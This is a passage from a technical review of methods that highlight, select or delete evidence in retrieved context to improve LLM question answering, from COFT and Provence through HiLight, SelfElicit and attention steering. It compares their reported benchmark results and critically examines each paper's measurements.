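Lv and colleagues' question-answering experiments are probably better evidence than the FELM result, though less famous. In them, the model generates its own answer, and the comparison includes a plain model given the same documents without highlights. Lv and colleagues define their plain model as one without retrieval, but its scores fall as the documents get worse, so it must have been given them.

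The questions come from three standard sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (questions written by trivia enthusiasts) and WebQ (also search-style questions). Lv and colleagues kept only questions for which the search had found a relevant document and the retrieved text was longer than 1,500 words, which left between 1,073 and 5,148 questions per set. They then varied the share of distractors and shuffled the order.

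The table shows exact match without marks and then with them. At 80% noise, four documents in five are distractors.

| Question set and noise | Vicuna-33B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 15.7 → 19.7 | 25.9 → 33.6 | 53.3 → 57.3 |
| Natural Questions, 0% | 21.5 → 26.7 | 49.8 → 53.9 | 63.5 → 64.3 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 42.4 → 49.2 | 67.4 → 74.3 | 45.3 → 54.4 |
| TriviaQA, 0% | 56.9 → 59.8 | 75.5 → 79.2 | 62.5 → 66.7 |
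| WebQ, 80% | 9.2 → 13.8 | 13.9 → 27.6 | 19.7 → 24.6 |
| WebQ, 0% | 22.8 → 26.5 | 35.4 → 38.7 | 19.4 → 29.7 |

Every score goes up with highlighting. The average gain is 6.9 points at 80% noise and 4.2 points with no noise, as expected if marks help models ignore distractors. However, GPT-4 gained more on WebQ with no distractors than at 80% noise. Each set has over a thousand questions, so a gain of seven points is very unlikely to be chance, though GPT-4's gain of 0.8 points on Natural Questions with no noise could be.

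These gains are far smaller than the ones on FELM but similar to later results. The trained selector in Li and colleagues' *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* improved on the best competing method by 1% to 6% on three question-answering sets. It is probably more realistic to expect a gain of a few points from highlighting than a gain of thirty.

Highlighting also recovers only part of the accuracy lost to distractors. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's exact match fell 23.9 points, from 49.8 with clean documents to 25.9 at 80% noise. COFT recovered 7.7 of those points, about a third. A search engine that returned fewer distractors could in principle prevent much more of the loss.

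Some of the gain may also come from how the answers are worded. COFT's prompt asks for an answer in simple words with no explanation, which suits exact match. Lv and colleagues do not give the plain model's prompt. On clean WebQ documents, GPT-4's exact match rose by 10.3 points, but its F1, a more lenient score, rose by only 3.4. This could happen if many of its answers were already right and only became shorter. But with ChatGPT on Natural Questions at 80% noise, F1 rose more than exact match, by 14.8 points compared with 7.7, so wording cannot explain the whole gain.

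Even these experiments measure only accuracy. Lv and colleagues do not separate wrong answers into inventions, refusals and badly worded answers. When most of the documents are distractors, it is reasonable to think that many of the wrong answers were names taken from the wrong document and that marks prevented some of them, but nobody counted these errors.

### Position and reading comprehension

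Lv and colleagues also moved the one useful document through five positions, using Natural Questions again. Without marks, ChatGPT's exact match was 28.1 when this document came first, 20.5 when it came third and 26.9 when it came last. With COFT, the scores were 35.6, 31.0 and 35.2. COFT reduced the dip in the middle from 7.6 points to 4.6 for ChatGPT, from 6.6 to 2.0 for Vicuna and from 2.9 to 1.6 for GPT-4. For all three models, marks helped most when the useful document was in the middle.

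The reading comprehension test uses RACE, a collection of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students. Here too, the plain model reads the same passage without highlights, and there is no retrieval. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Exam level | Vicuna-33B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 44.8 → 68.4 | 65.6 → 73.4 | 78.9 → 89.1 |
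| Middle school | 74.2 → 81.3 | 81.6 → 85.8 | 88.4 → 89.9 |

The high-school gains are large for passages that average about 350 words, but it is unclear whether highlighting the evidence caused them. In the published example, an article about youth and money, none of the marked words points to the answer. The prompt for this task also lets the model ignore marked content that is unimportant, so the gains may come from closer attention to the passage.

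GPT-4's results support this reading to some extent. Asking it to reason step by step, without marks, raised its high-school score from 78.9 to 87.9, only 1.2 points below COFT. But ChatGPT's score fell to 56.3 when it was asked to do the same. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so on short passages like these they would probably gain about as little from marks as GPT-4 did once it was reasoning.

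## Training a model to pick the evidence

COFT chooses words with a fixed formula, which can miss a sentence such as "It topped the country chart in November 1980" because the song's name isn't in it. A trained selector can learn from examples that "it" refers to the song and that the sentence answers a question about when the song reached number one. The examples can come from a larger language model or from existing datasets that record which text supports each answer. Developers can also train the selector without such examples by rewarding it whenever the answering model gets a question right. A few methods train no selector and use the answering model itself to choose the evidence.

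### Copying a larger model's citations

In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to remove the sentences of a retrieved passage that do not help answer the question. They started from DeBERTa, an encoder, which is a language model that computes a representation of each token but does not write text. Provence reads the question and one passage as a single input. For each token of the passage, it outputs the probability that the token should stay. It keeps a whole sentence if more than half of the sentence's tokens pass a probability threshold.

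Suppose the question is when "On the Road Again" reached number one. If seven of the eight words in "It topped the country chart in November 1980" pass the threshold, Provence keeps the whole sentence. If only the four words of the song's title pass in the nine-word sentence "'On the Road Again' is about life on tour", Provence drops that sentence. The answering model then sees "It" without the title it refers to. To avoid this, Chirkova and colleagues always kept the first line of each passage, which holds the page title.

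Provence can handle the sentence about the chart because it reads the sentence together with the question and the rest of the passage. RECOMP, an earlier method, converts the question and each sentence into separate vectors and keeps the sentences whose vectors are closest to the question's. The sentence about the chart could describe any hit song when read alone. RECOMP also keeps a preset number of sentences, while Provence can keep any number, including all or none.

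The training labels come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model. Chirkova and colleagues took 370,000 search queries from MS MARCO, a public collection, and retrieved five passages for each. They numbered the sentences and told Llama to answer the question from the passage alone, citing the sentences it used, or to write "No answer". They labeled the cited sentences as the ones to keep. Llama produced a citation about 90% of the time, and the researchers discarded the cases where it answered without one. Asking for an answer with citations worked better than asking Llama to list any relevant information.

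Many retrieval systems already run a reranker, which reads the same question and passages. Provence can rerank and select sentences in one pass, so the selection costs almost no extra time. For this version, the training minimises

loss = −Σ log *P*(correct label for each token) + 0.05 × (old ranking score − new ranking score)².

The second term keeps the model's ranking scores close to those of the reranker it started from.

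Chirkova and colleagues tested Provence on seven sets of questions, covering topics such as biomedicine, university courses and the news. It removed 50% to 80% of the text, depending on the set, and Llama-2-7B's answers were about as accurate as with the full passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia entities, accuracy improved. The researchers chose Llama-2-7B because it is a weak model and so depends more on the passages. A language model graded the answers for accuracy, not for hallucination.

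Chirkova and colleagues tested Provence by putting the answer to a simple question at different places in unrelated Wikipedia passages. Provence usually found the answer, but less often at the very start or end of a passage, probably because few training examples had evidence there. It works only in English. It also reads one passage at a time, so it cannot use one passage to judge whether a sentence in another is relevant.

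Zilliz, a database company, describes a similar selector in *How We Built a Semantic Highlight Model To Save Token Cost* (2026). Semantic Highlight averages the token scores within each sentence, handles English and Chinese, and reads up to 8,192 tokens at once. Qwen3 8B labelled the nearly 5 million training samples. It had to write out its reasoning before choosing sentences, which Zilliz expected to reduce labelling errors. Despite the product's name, the company mainly recommends extraction, which sends only the chosen sentences to the answering model.

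Zilliz illustrates Semantic Highlight with the question "Who wrote The Killing of a Sacred Deer?" The first sentence of the passage names the film's screenwriters, Yorgos Lanthimos and Efthymis Filippou, and the third says that the story is based on a play by Euripides. Semantic Highlight scored these sentences 0.915 and 0.719, while XProvence, a multilingual version of Provence, scored them 0.133 and 0.947. XProvence kept only the distracting sentence about Euripides. Semantic Highlight kept both, so the answering model would still have to choose between the screenwriters and Euripides. Zilliz also reports that its model came first on all four datasets it tried, but the company ran that comparison itself, and an independent test described below gave a less favorable result.

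In both methods, the selector learns which sentences another language model would cite. If that model mistakes Euripides for the answer, the selector learns the same error. Neither method checks during training whether the chosen sentences help the answering model.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, Li and colleagues train a small selector to mark evidence in the context. A larger answering model, which stays unchanged, reads the marked text, and the selector gets a reward that depends on the answer. The method, HiLight, needs questions with known answers but no labelled evidence. For questions with short answers, the reward is the average of exact match and F1, so a partly correct answer receives some reward.

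The selector is a Qwen3 model with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, depending on the task. It reads the question and the context and gives each context token a score *z*, which it converts to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. In use, the selector picks the tokens with the highest probabilities until it reaches the highlight budget. For question answering, the budget is 15% of the context, or 150 tokens in a context of 1,000.

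Single tokens would make poor highlights, so HiLight merges the tokens it picks into one span when they are adjacent or have at most ten tokens between them. For example, if it picks "Honeysuckle" and "soundtrack" with eight tokens between them, it marks the whole stretch. It then puts a tag before and after each span to label it as important.

However, HiLight bridges gaps after it applies the budget, so the marks can cover much more than 15% of the text. If the 150 tokens were evenly spread, the gaps between them would be five or six tokens long, and HiLight would bridge them and mark almost everything. This is probably rare, since the high scores cluster in a few places in the example that Li and colleagues plot.

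During training, the selector has to try different markings to find out which ones work. For each question, it draws four random selections, in which a token with probability 0.88 appears 88% of the time. HiLight trims any selection that exceeds the budget, and the answering model answers the question once for each. Each selection then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the others:

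advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The policy-gradient update, a standard method in reinforcement learning, makes selections with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does so by minimising

loss = −¼ × Σ advantage × log *P*(selection).

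Because the advantages add up to zero, the push on a token's score *z* is the sum of the advantages of the selections that included it, divided by four. If "Honeysuckle Rose" was in the first and fourth selections, its tokens get a push of (1 + 1)/4 = +0.5. If "November 1980" was only in the second, its tokens get −0.25. A token in all four gets zero, since there is no selection without it to show whether it helped. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the selector learns nothing from the answers to that question.

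Four answers are a noisy basis for judging hundreds of tokens, since an irrelevant word gets credit whenever it appears in a successful selection. Over many questions, these errors should roughly cancel out. Li and colleagues used 10,000 training questions for each question-answering task, which means 40,000 calls to the answering model. Two further terms in the loss keep the selector trying new selections and hold its average probability near the budget.

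With Qwen3-14B as the answering model, HiLight raised exact match from 0.556 to 0.606 on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, exact match rose from 0.586 to 0.661. The best of five methods for automatically improving the prompt's wording reached 0.593 on HotpotQA and 0.644 on SQuAD 2.0, so rewording the prompt achieved much of the gain without any marks. Random marks under the same budget lowered the HotpotQA score to 0.521, which suggests that the benefit comes from where the marks are placed.

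The selector also learned to pick roughly the same evidence as people. HotpotQA's annotators recorded which sentences support each answer. Li and colleagues compared these sentences with the tokens that the selector gave a probability above 0.5, and found an overlap of 0.68 F1 for a selector with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.78 for one with 8 billion. But the larger selector improved the answers only slightly, raising exact match from 0.593 to 0.609.

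The table compares HiLight on HotpotQA with other ways to help the same answering model.

| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.556 | 0.706 |
| Language model that writes the numbers of the sentences to mark, trained with the same reward | 0.572 | 0.712 |
| Short learned prefix added to the prompt | 0.587 | 0.727 |
| HiLight | 0.606 | 0.741 |
| GPT-5 mini choosing the sentences to mark, without training | 0.612 | 0.766 |

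GPT-5 mini, with no training for the task, did slightly better than HiLight, so training with the reward seems mainly to bring a small selector up to the level of a much stronger model. That is useful when speed or cost matters. Using GPT-5 mini as a selector makes little sense, though, because it scored 0.646 when it answered the questions itself.

HiLight needs a new selector for each task, although Li and colleagues found that a trained selector can help answering models it was not trained with. The selector also uses its full highlighting budget even when the context contains no evidence.

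### Judging many spans at once

Selection gets harder as the context grows. When Li and colleagues added distractors to HotpotQA and let the selector choose four sentences, it found 75.5% of the supporting sentences at 8,000 tokens and 68.9% at 32,000. *CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studies this problem for searches that return hundreds of candidate spans.

Their example is a question about which river flows through the city that hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics. One span says that London hosted the Games, and another says that the Thames flows through London. The second span looks irrelevant without the first, so a selector needs access to the other candidates when it evaluates each one.

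A model can judge the candidates separately, running once per candidate with all the candidates in view. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers, this took 20 seconds and about 293,000 input tokens per question. Judging all the candidates in a single pass took 0.9 seconds and about 11,400 tokens. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the single pass with a decision model from the company Perplexity, which gives each candidate a yes-or-no score without writing any text. With room for 1,024 tokens of selected text, the single pass found 42.8% of the evidence, compared with 48.4% for separate passes.

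The decision model selects evidence less accurately as the number of candidates grows. Dasgupta and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen piece of evidence scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect selection gives 1. On QAMPARI, the model's AUROC fell from 0.785 with 8 candidates to 0.683 with 256. More distractors alone would not lower AUROC, because each comparison involves only one pair, so the model must have become worse at telling evidence from distractors.

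On a set of 15 questions, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 128 lowered AUROC from 0.800 to 0.652. More candidates also mean longer input, so Dasgupta and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of candidates fixed. With 128 candidates, another 14,000 tokens raised AUROC slightly, from 0.652 to 0.690. It seems that the number of simultaneous judgements overloads the model, but they do not regard the cause as proven, because the test used so few questions and the larger candidate sets also contained different distractors.

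Their remedy, CURATOR, is the same decision model trained further on sets of 8 to 128 candidates. The labels come from the supporting evidence recorded in QAMPARI, HotpotQA and a third set of multi-hop questions. Some candidate sets contain plenty of evidence, some exactly three supporting spans, and some none.

In large candidate sets, distractors far outnumber evidence. With three supporting spans among 128 candidates, a model that rejects everything is right 97.7% of the time. CURATOR's loss therefore averages the errors on evidence and on distractors separately and adds the two averages. In this example, each supporting span has a weight of 1/3 and each distractor a weight of 1/125, so missing one supporting span adds as much to the loss as about 42 equally large errors on distractors.

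The table shows AUROC on QAMPARI after different kinds of training.

| Training | 8 candidates | 128 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original decision model) | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| One candidate at a time | 0.858 | 0.772 | 0.756 |
| Sets of up to 16 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Sets of 8 to 128 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Full CURATOR, trained for longer | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.954 |

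Training on one candidate at a time raised the scores, but they still fell by about 0.10 as the candidate sets grew. Training on small sets removed the decline, even for sets 16 times larger than any in training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the one-at-a-time version trained only on QAMPARI and the others on all three datasets. Still, the model appears to have mainly needed practice judging several candidates together, with training on large sets adding a smaller improvement.

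CURATOR found 54.7% of the QAMPARI evidence within 1,024 tokens, more than separate passes had found, using about as much compute as the original single pass. It also did better than the original model on legal contracts and financial reports, although its training data included neither.

CURATOR passes only the spans it selects to the answering model, and its effect on answers depends on how much text that model receives. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions, a model with 120 billion parameters answered 48.7% correctly with 128 tokens of CURATOR's evidence, compared with 40.3% with the same amount chosen by the original decision model. With 2,048 tokens, which left room for most of the useful text, better selection made almost no difference (56.8% compared with 56.6%).

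### The answering model as its own selector

A separate selector may be unnecessary if the answering model already finds the evidence but fails to use it. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In the later layers, sentences with evidence received far more attention than the rest of the context, even when the model answered incorrectly. This fits Salvatore, Wang and Zhang's argument that information in the middle of a long input is not lost.

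SelfElicit uses these weights to mark sentences in the context. The model reads the question and context and generates one token. SelfElicit averages that token's attention to the words in each sentence across the last half of the model's layers. It marks every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top one. With scores of 8, 5 and 2, for instance, it marks the first two sentences. The model then reads the marked text from the beginning and answers.

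In one example, the question is which South Australian city Walter Giffen's home suburb belongs to. Without marks, the model answered "Norwood", which is the suburb. After SelfElicit marked the sentence describing Norwood as a suburb of Adelaide, the model answered correctly.

The table shows the exact-match scores without and with SelfElicit.

| Model | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
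|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 68.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 79.4 | 59.7 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.8 → 75.9 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 78.0 → 80.0 | 59.3 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4 → 74.3 | 61.4 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 83.6 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Mistral-12B | 59.2 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 54.9 | 72.9 → 82.6 | 54.8 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 → 69.1 | 58.3 → 59.6 | 77.4 → 78.1 | 62.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 → 73.3 | 60.0 → 65.6 | 79.0 → 82.1 | 62.7 → 66.8 |

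Scores rose in 23 of the 24 cases, and the average gain over all 24 was 3.5 points. Marking selected sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's HotpotQA score from 58.9 to 68.5, while marking the entire context as important raised it only to 60.7, so most of the improvement came from marking the right sentences. This whole-context comparison is a better control than any in the COFT experiments on FELM.

These scores cannot be strict exact match. An answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 1, so average exact match cannot exceed average F1. But on HotpotQA, Mistral-7B scores 70.4 on exact match and 45.6 on F1. Liu and colleagues probably counted any answer that contained the reference as a match. Their headline improvement of 5.0% to 11.7% also includes F1, which rises when a model gives the same answer in fewer words. Mistral-7B's F1 on HotpotQA rose by 16 points while its exact match rose by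 3.9, so much of the F1 gain probably came from changes in wording.

SelfElicit is faster than asking the model to copy out the evidence first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average time per question was 0.22 seconds without marks, 0.26 with SelfElicit and 1.67 with copying, and SelfElicit usually scored higher than copying. But it needs access to the attention weights, which companies with closed models do not provide.

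Highlighted Chain of Thought works with closed models because it needs only a prompt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted the model to rewrite the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then reason step by step, putting the same tags around each fact when it used it. The prompt includes eight examples. To make them, the researchers tagged 15 questions and answers by hand, and GPT-4o used these as a pattern for examples suited to each dataset. They tagged a phrase if the question couldn't be answered without it.

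For example, one problem is to find the maximum of *ab*²*c*³*d*⁴ when the four numbers add up to 10, with the added condition that *a* is 10 and the others are 0. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Gemini-1.5-Flash ignored that condition and gave an answer above 27,000, but with the tags it used the condition and answered 0.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the method with ordinary step-by-step prompts on five models and 22 tasks. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points in both arithmetic and question answering, 2.5 in logical reasoning and 2.0 on a group of hard or long tasks. They also report a gain of 11.4 points on puzzles and maths problems with added conditions, but they list one model's average without tags as 40.5, although its three scores average 50.0. Correcting this error reduces the gain to 9.0 points.

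Nguyen and colleagues also report less hallucination, with Gemini-1.5-Flash's score on SelfCheckGPT falling from 21.2 to 14.9. This method samples several answers to the same question and uses a second model to check whether they agree. Invented details tend to vary between attempts, so disagreement suggests hallucination. But a model that repeats the same false statement every time still gets a good score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tags made answers more uniform, which lowers the score whether or not the answers are correct. The lower score is therefore only indirect evidence that the answers contained fewer false or unsupported statements.

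Highlighted Chain of Thought would also be awkward to use with retrieved documents, because the model has to repeat the text it tags. In most of the tests, the key facts were in a short question, which the model could easily repeat. To tag ten retrieved documents, it would have to reproduce all of them. On two tasks with extremely long questions, the tags gave no significant advantage.

### Selectors compared on research papers

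Most of these methods have been tested only by their own developers. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) compares several selectors on the same passages from research papers about language processing. The paper's own system shows users the selected spans word for word, without an answering model, so it cannot invent statements, but it can still select irrelevant ones.

The test has 20 machine-written search queries with five retrieved passages each. The researchers read all 100 query-passage pairs and judged 53 of the passages irrelevant. In the other 47, they highlighted the spans that best answered the query. The table shows how well the words each selector chose matched the words the researchers highlighted, in percent.

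| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on research papers | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 with a prompt | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B with a prompt for longer spans | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small with a prompt for longer spans | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Provence | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
| Semantic Highlight | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |

The best selector was also one of the smallest, with 150 million parameters. Recski and colleagues trained it on labels from Qwen 3.6 35B, and it outperformed that model by 7 points, perhaps partly because they filtered the labels first. They also chose its threshold by comparing scores on the same 100 pairs they used to test it, so its result is somewhat better than it would be on new pairs.

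Provence and Semantic Highlight did much worse, but they had trained on general web searches, while the small model had trained on the same collection of papers as the test. A second version of the small model, also trained on other kinds of text, scored 46.3. Semantic Highlight scored lower than Provence, although it came first in Zilliz's own comparison. It was more precise than Provence but missed over three quarters of the words the researchers highlighted.

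With only 20 queries, differences of a few points mean little. Which text should be highlighted is also partly a matter of opinion. The researchers highlighted a single 92-character sentence in one passage and three quarters of the text in another. They annotated the passages themselves and did not measure how much they agreed with each other.

The selectors differed most clearly on irrelevant passages. The small model highlighted nothing in 60 of the 100 passages, while Mistral Small, with the prompt for longer spans, highlighted nothing in 35. Since 53 passages were irrelevant, Mistral Small must have highlighted something in at least 18 of them, and the small model must have skipped at least 7 relevant ones. About half of the small model's training passages contained no evidence, which probably taught it when to select nothing. HiLight and SelfElicit were not in the comparison, but by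 design they would have marked something in all 53 irrelevant passages.

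## Marking the text, steering attention or deleting the rest

Once a selector has chosen the key spans, the system can mark them in the text, change the answering model's internal calculations to give them more weight, or delete everything else. In the COFT and HiLight experiments, marking gave better results than deletion on the same selections, but only deletion shortens the input.

### Marks and the prompts that explain them

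Lv and colleagues chose double asterisks for COFT because models train on a lot of web text, which probably contains many important words marked this way. On FELM, the prompt includes the instruction to "pay close attention to the content in the symbol", followed by the asterisks. The question-answering prompt also lets the model ignore marked content that is not important. They left other symbols to future work.

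HiLight marks text with the tags "start_important" and "end_important". The product recommendation prompt includes an instruction to treat the tagged text as especially important. The question-answering prompt mentions that some of the evidence is tagged but gives no instruction about the tags, perhaps because their names already make their purpose clear.

Li and colleagues tested whether the format matters. They trained HiLight's selector with the default tags, then replaced the tags with six other formats while keeping the selected spans the same. The formats included double asterisks, square brackets, curly brackets and the HTML tag for bold type. In this test, the model read a customer's past product reviews and ranked 40 products by how likely the customer was to buy each one next. The right product was among the 40 for 1,000 customers. Without marks, the model put it in the top ten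 for 42.0% of them. With the default tags, the figure was 53.6%, and with the other formats it was between 52.9% and 53.2%. (The published rates are much lower because they also count about 17,600 customers for whom the right product was not on the list.)

Double asterisks, the format COFT uses, came last, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The formats differed more on NDCG, which gives more credit the higher the right product ranks. Asterisks kept 78% of the default tags' gain there, and HTML bold kept 96%. The default tags had an advantage because the selector had trained with them. Li and colleagues tested this only on shopping data, but there is no obvious reason the format should matter much more for answering questions.

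The rest of the prompt can matter more than the marks. Li and colleagues tried five prompts on HotpotQA, and marks raised exact match by 1.8 to 5.2 points with all of them. Without marks, the shortest prompt, which specified only the answer format, reduced the score from 55.6% to 42.6%, a loss more than twice as large as the biggest gain from marks.

Older models sometimes did worse when text was marked. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) put asterisks around the key part of the input for LLaMA-7B, and its average score over four tasks fell from 67.3 to 49.4. Almost all of this fall came from two tasks in which they marked an instruction, such as a request for a particular output format. In the other two tasks they marked evidence, which is closer to highlighting in retrieved context. When the model had to name a person's occupation after reading a biography,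 marking raised accuracy from 87.4% to 90.6%. When it read an old fact and a new fact that replaced it, the share of cases in which it preferred the new one hardly changed, from 58.5% to 57.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that asterisks worked poorly because emphasis marks are rare in training data, while Lv and colleagues chose them because they thought such marks were common. Results from newer models fit Lv and colleagues' view better. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the two evidence tasks with three Qwen3 and two Gemma3 models in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. Asterisks improved the main score on both tasks for all five models, although the Gemma3 models did slightly worse on the new-fact task when the questions were reworded.

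### More attention is not proof of better use

Lv and colleagues also examined how the marks affect attention inside a model. In an example from Vicuna-33B, they plotted the attention between the words of a passage before and after adding asterisks. With the asterisks, the marked words received more attention and had stronger links to the other words.

The picture suggests that the marks affect the model's internal calculations, but it does not show that the extra attention improves the answers. Lv and colleagues do not compare it with a picture of random marks, which might attract just as much attention. They also do not show that attention rose more when the marks corrected a wrong answer. In the SelfElicit experiments, models also paid a lot of attention to the evidence even when they answered incorrectly.

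Attention steering is a better test. It changes the model's attention directly, without changing the text, so we can see whether the answer changes.

### Steering attention

A language model calculates attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and different heads pick up different relationships between words. Zhang and colleagues' method, PASTA, reduces the attention that selected heads give to everything outside the key spans. If *A* is the original attention weight of a token, the new weight is

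*A* / *C* for a token in a key span, and *α* × *A* / *C* for any other token.

Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.01. *C* makes the new weights add up to 1. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the key sentence and 90% to the rest of the input, *C* is 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.109, and the key sentence's share rises to 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92%.

PASTA's results depend on which attention heads it steers. In one test, steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results than steering none, probably because the model could no longer use other information it needed. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that worked well on every task. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. They also warn against setting *α* to 0, which would hide the unselected text from the steered heads and, if done in every head, would amount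 to deleting that text.

On the new-fact task, when PASTA steered attention towards the new fact, LLaMA-7B ranked it above the old one in 98.8% of cases, up from 58.5% without steering. In one example, the prompt describes Kevin Garnett as a former professional basketball player who now plays baseball. On the occupation task, steering raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.5%. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues had chosen the attention heads using other tasks. The text was the same with and without steering, so the change in attention must have caused the improvement.

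However, the new facts in this task are invented, so a high score means that the model follows the supplied text even when that text is false. PASTA therefore reduces hallucination in the sense of unsupported statements, but the test does not measure whether answers are true. The dataset also supplied the key spans, so PASTA was not tested on spans that a selector had chosen wrongly.

*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2024) changes the model's output scores rather than its attention. A model scores every possible next token and usually picks one of the highest. The method runs the model once with the full input and once with the key text masked. The difference between a token's two scores shows how much the key text contributes to that token's score, and the method multiplies that contribution.

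Suppose the next word could be "Honeysuckle", with a score of 5, or "Smokey", with a score of 6. Masking the key sentence lowers "Honeysuckle" to 2 and leaves "Smokey" at 6, so the sentence contributes 3 points to "Honeysuckle" and none to "Smokey". If the method doubles that contribution, "Honeysuckle" scores 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, above "Smokey" at 6.

Tian and Zhang designed the method for writing programs, where a model can drift away from the user's request as its code gets longer. In their best result, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 88.5% of the problems in a standard benchmark, up from 75.6%. But they apply the method only when the model's first program fails a test, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

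The third method, SEKA, changes the key vectors before the model uses them to calculate attention. Each input token has a key vector, and the token the model is currently processing has a query vector. The better the two match, the more attention the earlier token gets. Li, Niu and colleagues compared the key vectors of the same words in prompts with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In some attention heads, the vectors shifted in a consistent direction when the question was relevant. SEKA strengthens the part of each highlighted token's key vector that points in that direction, which usually increases the attention the token receives.

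The table shows average scores for the five Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, from the experiments by Li and colleagues.

| Method | New-fact task | Occupation task |
|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 44.4 | 84.5 |
| Asterisks | 53.1 | 87.7 |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 81.3 | 51.6 |
| SEKA with random directions | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 |

On the new-fact task, all the steering methods did far better than asterisks. The prompt in this task contains two conflicting statements, and the model's training favours the old one, so the new one needs strong emphasis. The occupation task is more like ordinary question answering from documents, because the first sentence names the occupation and the rest of the biography is a distraction. Here SEKA was only 3.4 points better than asterisks, and with Qwen3-14B asterisks were slightly better. Selective Prompt Anchoring made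 all five models much worse at this task, though Tian and Zhang might have tuned it better.

SEKA also did fairly well with random directions in the same heads, so its effect may come more from strengthening the highlighted tokens in the right heads than from finding a special direction for relevance.

Only one of these experiments used a long context with many distractors. Li, Niu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer, and steered attention towards roughly passages 5 to 25. With SEKA, accuracy rose when the answer was in the middle and became higher there than at either end, reversing the usual U-shaped pattern. Steering towards all 30 passages did not help in the middle, and PASTA generally made accuracy worse than no steering. The experiment shows that steering can counteract position bias, but because the researchers boosted a broad range of positions,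 it does not show how well steering would work with a selector that picks out the evidence.

SEKA is also much faster than the other two. On inputs of about 4,400 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per question without steering, 0.58 with SEKA, 1.58 with PASTA and 5.87 with Selective Prompt Anchoring. PASTA has to store the full table of attention weights between tokens, which modern software avoids to save time and memory. When the model processed ten questions at once, PASTA increased peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes.

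All three methods require access to the model's internals. PASTA edits attention weights, SEKA edits key vectors, and Selective Prompt Anchoring needs the raw output scores and a way to mask part of the input. Closed-model providers do not normally give this access, so their customers can only use marks or deletion. SEKA looks promising for firms that run open models, but the experiments do not compare it with marks on ordinary multi-hop questions or count the model's false statements.

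### Deleting the rest

Extraction has a longer history than marking in this field. FILCO, from 2023, trained a model to reduce each retrieved passage to its useful parts. One version of RECOMP kept whole sentences, and another wrote a summary. LongLLMLingua removed individual tokens and moved the most relevant documents to favourable positions in the input. Researchers call this kind of shortening "prompt compression", and its main aim is to save computing time and money.

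Early tests of compression mostly measured accuracy or similarity to the original text. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also measured hallucination. It tested six compression methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, in most cases removing half of the text. All six methods increased hallucination to some degree, mainly because they lost information. The study's two hallucination rates come from earlier work on factual errors, so they probably measure false statements more than unsupported ones.

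Some of the same methods raised scores on long documents. On questions that needed several documents, average F1 rose from 0.095 with the full text to 0.334 with LongLLMLingua. The first score is surprisingly low, so part of the gain may come from a change in the length or wording of the answers. Even so, the results are a reason not to use accuracy as a measure of hallucination. A shorter text can help a model find more answers but also make it more likely to invent something when the necessary detail is missing.

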